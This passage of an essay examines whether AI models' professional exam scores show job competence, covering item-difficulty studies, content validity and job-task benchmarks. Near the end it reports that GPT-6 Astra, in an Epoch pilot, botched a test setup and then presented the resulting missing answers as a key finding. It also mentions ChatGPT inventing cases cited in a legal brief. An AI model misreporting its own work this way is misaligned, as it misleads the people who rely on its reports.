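A model can also get a question right without the skill that the examiner meant to test. Nori and colleagues describe a question about a man who had had heartburn for ten years. The question included a photograph of his esophagus, which GPT-4 could not see. The model still chose the correct cause, because the patient's history pointed to the most common explanation.

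This was sensible reasoning, and a medical student might reason the same way. But the student can normally read the photograph too, and an examiner has no reason to doubt that. In the Spanish study, García-Hidalgo and colleagues withheld the images, and the models still got 71.2 percent of the image questions right on the nursing and pharmacy exams.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues also looked for cruder shortcuts. A simple program that used only surface features, such as the length of each option, picked the right answer 34.4 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Always choosing the longest option worked just as well. After the researchers adjusted for how hard people found the questions, the models were not clearly better on those the program could solve. These shortcuts cannot explain scores above 90 percent, though the models may have used subtler ones.

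### Which questions are hard

The main result of the Spanish study concerns item difficulty, measured by the share of test-takers who answer a question correctly. If a model had the same kind of ability as the candidates, only more of it, the questions that people found hardest should also be the ones that models missed most often.

How hard a question was for people correlated only moderately with how hard it was for models. For the 828 questions with complete data, the correlation was 0.40, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relationship. It ranged from 0.30 on the medical exam to 0.49 on the psychology exam.

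Part of the mismatch comes from the high scores. All 12 configurations got 668 of the 828 questions right, and it is impossible to rank questions by difficulty if nobody misses them. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated what the correlation would be if people and models shared a single scale of difficulty and the models had a fixed advantage on every question:

log-odds of a correct answer (model) = log-odds of a correct answer (person) + advantage

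Suppose the model's advantage multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 20. A question that half of the candidates get right has odds of 1 to 1. For the model, the odds become 20 to 1, or a chance of about 95 percent. A question that only a fifth of candidates get right has odds of 1 to 4, which become 5 to 1, or about 83 percent. The model does better than the candidates on both questions, but the second is still harder than the first for both.

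The researchers set the advantage to match the models' real average score and ran the simulation 2,000 times. It predicted a correlation of 0.63, and no run produced one as low as 0.40. It also predicted that there would be about 51 questions that most candidates got wrong and every model got right, but there were actually 147.

The models therefore did better than expected, and the result is no evidence that they lacked medical knowledge. When a student correctly answers a question that most others miss, an examiner can assume that she has mastered the easier material and probably understands the subject well. The result weakens this inference for models, because some questions may be hard for people only because they depend on an obscure fact, which a model can store as easily as a common one.

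The models resembled the candidates in which wrong answers they chose. When they made a mistake, they picked the wrong answer most popular among candidates 63.7 percent of the time, almost exactly what the researchers expected from how tempting candidates had found each wrong option.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their findings. They ran each configuration once, on exams from a single year, and the 12 configurations came from only two model families. They ruled out only one version of a shared ability scale. They did not measure clinical work, so the results cannot show whether the models would do it well. They also did not compare the candidates with a second group of people, such as experienced specialists, who might find different questions hard from the ones the candidates did, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch is specific to machines.

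The premise about other abilities is therefore neither proven nor refuted. Better models may have many of the abilities that an examiner takes for granted in a person, and Mitchell's reworded question is no longer good evidence that they lack them. Finding out whether a model has these abilities requires testing them directly. Even a new, uncontaminated exam would not be enough, because its questions would still rely on which abilities usually occur together in people.

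## Whether the exam covers the job

If an exam leaves out much of a job, a model could do the job badly even if its score is accurate, it memorized no answers, and it has all of a human candidate's abilities. The last premise of the inference is therefore that the exam has content validity, meaning that it covers enough of the job.

### A bar question and a legal assignment

The bar question about Hale, Pike and the boat gives candidates every fact they need. In practice, the dispute might reach a lawyer as an email from Pike:

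> Hale promised me his boat and then sold it to someone else. Can you get it back?

The lawyer has to find the facts first. If Hale's letter required a reply to reach him by June 6, Pike's acceptance probably came too late and there was no contract. Pike may not mention this, because he does not know it matters. The lawyer also has to find out what Pike wants. Courts seldom order a seller to hand over an ordinary boat, and the usual remedy is the extra cost of a replacement. If a similar boat costs $10,500, Pike's claim is worth about $1,000, which may be less than the lawyer's fee. The best advice may be to write Hale a firm letter or to drop the claim.

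The Uniform Bar Exam tests general principles, so a lawyer must still look up her own state's rules, including how long a client has to sue. She must also check that the cases she cites exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. A multiple-choice test cannot detect this fault because it doesn't require test-takers to cite cases.

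The exam's performance test is closer to real work, but it still supplies the facts and the law. GPT-4 also ranked lower on the written half of the exam than on multiple choice.

Mistakes matter more in long tasks. A model that is right 98 percent of the time loses about four questions on a 200-question exam. In a legal task with 20 steps, each depending on the last, its chance of getting everything right is much lower:

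0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

About one in three such tasks would contain a mistake, assuming that errors are independent and nobody catches them. A careful worker would catch some, but the exam does not measure that ability either.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that exams overweight subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at. If so, a model's exam score tends to overstate how well it could do the job. They added in their AI Snake Oil post that a model has little to draw on when a lawyer asks about a new technology or court decision.

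Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would be somewhat better to compare models with professionals who have internet access, as they would at work. They preferred studies of professionals using AI tools, and wanted to start with qualitative research because nobody yet knew which numbers to collect. For example, a Microsoft executive had reported that 40 percent of the code submitted by users of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, was AI-generated and unmodified. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that if most of that was routine code that programmers would otherwise have copied and pasted, the productivity gain would be negligible.

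*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, while 38.2 percent drew on human exams or other existing sources. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

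### Medicine

Medical researchers have since moved beyond licensing questions. *DAYJOB* (2026) lists newer tests that use simulated clinical encounters, 300 tasks in an electronic health record, and 5,000 conversations graded against criteria written by physicians. More realistic studies have had mixed results.

Bean also led a randomized study of how members of the public use chatbots, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). The 1,298 participants read medical scenarios and had to identify a possible condition and decide what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they liked. On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5 percent of cases and the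 right course of action in less than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group.

The models in the study are now old, and their users were not doctors. But the study shows a problem that exams don't test for. An examiner has already selected the facts that matter, whereas a patient may leave out a symptom that would change the diagnosis. Users can also overlook or reject a correct suggestion.

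Microsoft tested a system, MAI-DxO, that had to find the facts of each case itself, using several AI agents to question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) announced the results in October, alongside a paper in *Science*. The system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians scored 22 percent without reference materials and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches (박, 2026, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). On cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

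*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticized an earlier version of the study for using only 21 generalists and restricting their access to textbooks and colleagues. The new study addresses part of this criticism by including a comparison in which physicians could use reference materials. The materials helped, but the physicians still scored 47 points below the AI system. The comparison still did not include specialists, who would normally handle such difficult cases. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) also noted that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

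A separate *Science* study also provides evidence of diagnostic skill. OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, some based on real emergency cases, according to epocrates' summary, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

The results are compatible because MAI-DxO chose its own questions and got its answers from a simulation, while members of the public had to decide what to tell a chatbot. Microsoft's study is strong evidence that AI can now do a central part of a doctor's work that licensing exams barely test, but weaker evidence about how well it would deal with a frightened or forgetful patient.

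### Tests built from office work

For law and other office work, the closest substitutes for exams are job-task tests, which researchers build from the work professionals do. In November 2025, Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, released the Professional Reasoning Benchmark (*PRBench*; Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 500 questions in law and 600 in finance, based on their own work and on what clients ask them. Another language model marks each answer against 10 to 30 criteria, with positive weights for good points and negative weights for errors.

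The models' best scores were 0.37 out of 1 on the 250 hardest legal questions and 0.39 on the 300 hardest finance questions, compared with about 0.5 on the full sets. Scores on the hardest questions were lower partly because the researchers chose those questions by how badly the models had done on them. Full marks also require a perfect answer, which a competent lawyer might not give.

Some answers in the study contained wrong legal or financial judgments. Others reached the right conclusion through incomplete or unclear reasoning, and would get full marks on a multiple-choice exam. The study's leading models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, are now well behind the best.

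OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals who designed them averaged 14 years' experience, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which (*ShellBench*, 2026). At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71 percent for GPT-5.2 that December. EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

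A high score on GDPval means the model's work is often as good as a professional's, but it doesn't show how bad the rest is. A dull slide deck and a contract with no liability clause can each count as one loss, though only the contract is likely to lead to a lawsuit.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2026) uses longer tasks, drawn from projects in 55 fields of digital work that had taken experts days or weeks. The models worked on virtual computers with professional software for up to five hours per task.

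In the results published in June 2026, the best setup, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, fully completed 24 percent of the tasks. It completed none of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier, where four other setups completed one each. On the easiest tier, it earned an average of 64.7 percent of the available marks but fully completed only 38.1 percent of the tasks. The same setup scores 82 percent on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work, so a high score on one practical test does not guarantee a high score on another.

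Newer models have improved on these results. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Agents' Last Exam among the tests on which the model set a new record. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, with 75.5 percent, on APEX-Agents, which has multi-hour tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. But *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) reported a best score of only 12 percent on a test covering law and ten other fields.

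The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects, mostly in design, media and technical work, and measures the share on which the AI's result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rise from 2.5 percent at launch to 15.8 percent with Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave the newer figure as 16.1 percent and said the rise took eight months.

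None of these percentages is the share of a job that AI can do. They depend on which tasks the designers chose and how strictly they graded them. The tests also have gaps of their own:

- The Professional Reasoning Benchmark asks questions that a model can answer by reasoning alone, so finding and checking sources is optional.
- GDPval supplies the reference files and a clear assignment, and nobody answers follow-up questions.
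- Agents' Last Exam leaves out physical work and anything without a checkable result. Its designers would reject "design a game with monsters", for example, but accept a request to reproduce an existing game.

In all of these tests, someone has already decided what needs doing, which Pike's lawyer had to work out for herself. Most of the tests also include no temptation to break a rule to get the job done. *ShellBench* compared seven sets of professional tasks and found a safety component only in AutomationBench, which puts misleading records and company rules among the files.

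### Ranking models and certifying one

Exam scores are still informative, because models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Model size may explain this pattern. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for the abilities behind people's test scores. When Kearns (2025) applied the method to language models in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, it produced one dominant factor that seemed to stand in for model size. People have no equivalent of size in this sense, so a pattern of scores that suggests general ability in a person may mean something different in a model.

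Kearns therefore built a statistical model with an extra step:

size → capabilities → test scores

In Kearns's statistical model, an AI system's size helps to predict its capabilities, and its capabilities predict its scores, with some measurement error. The model was more accurate than an existing method based on size and scores at predicting results on benchmarks it had not been fitted to. So a set of scores can be informative about tasks outside the test, but Kearns predicted results on other benchmarks, not performance at work.

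The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. On this index, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra first with 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164. The same two models did best when Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on the group's own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. This somewhat supports using benchmarks to rank models, but two leading models at one employer are a small sample, and the index is much broader than a professional exam.

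But the leading models met only 65 percent of the standards that Epoch sets for its staff, and Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newly tested models, including the two at the top of the index, met the employee standard.

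Ranking models only requires that better ones get higher scores. Certifying a model for a job also requires knowing what score is good enough, since even the highest-scoring model may fall short. An exam's pass mark cannot establish that score for a model, because examiners set it for people who bring other abilities and training to the job.

### Why people still take the exams

It can be consistent to trust exams for people even if they prove little about AI, because a license requires more than passing an exam. The exam can concentrate on knowledge when a candidate's training covers other parts of the job. Doctors' scores on the USMLE, the US medical licensing exam, also have some record of predicting patient outcomes.

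The objection is stronger against the bar exam, which predicts lawyers' performance poorly and which most states do not combine with supervised practice. Nevada's decision to require such practice is a reasonable response. Amarachi Mbakwe and others drew a similar lesson for medicine in *ChatGPT passing USMLE shines a spotlight on the flaws of medical education*, a paper that Narayanan and Kapoor recommended. The view that exams are poor evidence about machines is consistent with the view that some exams should also be better for people.

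A model could also go through something like supervised practice. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted studies of professionals using AI on real work, which would come close to that.

### Replacing professionals

In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the idea of ChatGPT replacing professionals "remains far-fetched." That was fair about ChatGPT then, but it would be too dismissive of the best systems of 2026. MAI-DxO diagnosed simulated patients far more accurately than generalist physicians, and models now complete many multi-hour tasks in corporate law and banking. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

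These are still only parts of jobs, and the rejected work at Epoch shows how much a human may have to fix. The evidence makes it plausible that AI could replace some professionals, but does not show that AI can do the whole job of a lawyer or doctor.

Narayanan and Kapoor's statistic about elevator operators does not strongly support their remark. It counts occupations that automation has eliminated, and an occupation can lose most of its workers without disappearing. If AI let one lawyer do the work of two and demand for legal work stayed the same, half of all lawyers would be out of work, but the census would still list the occupation.
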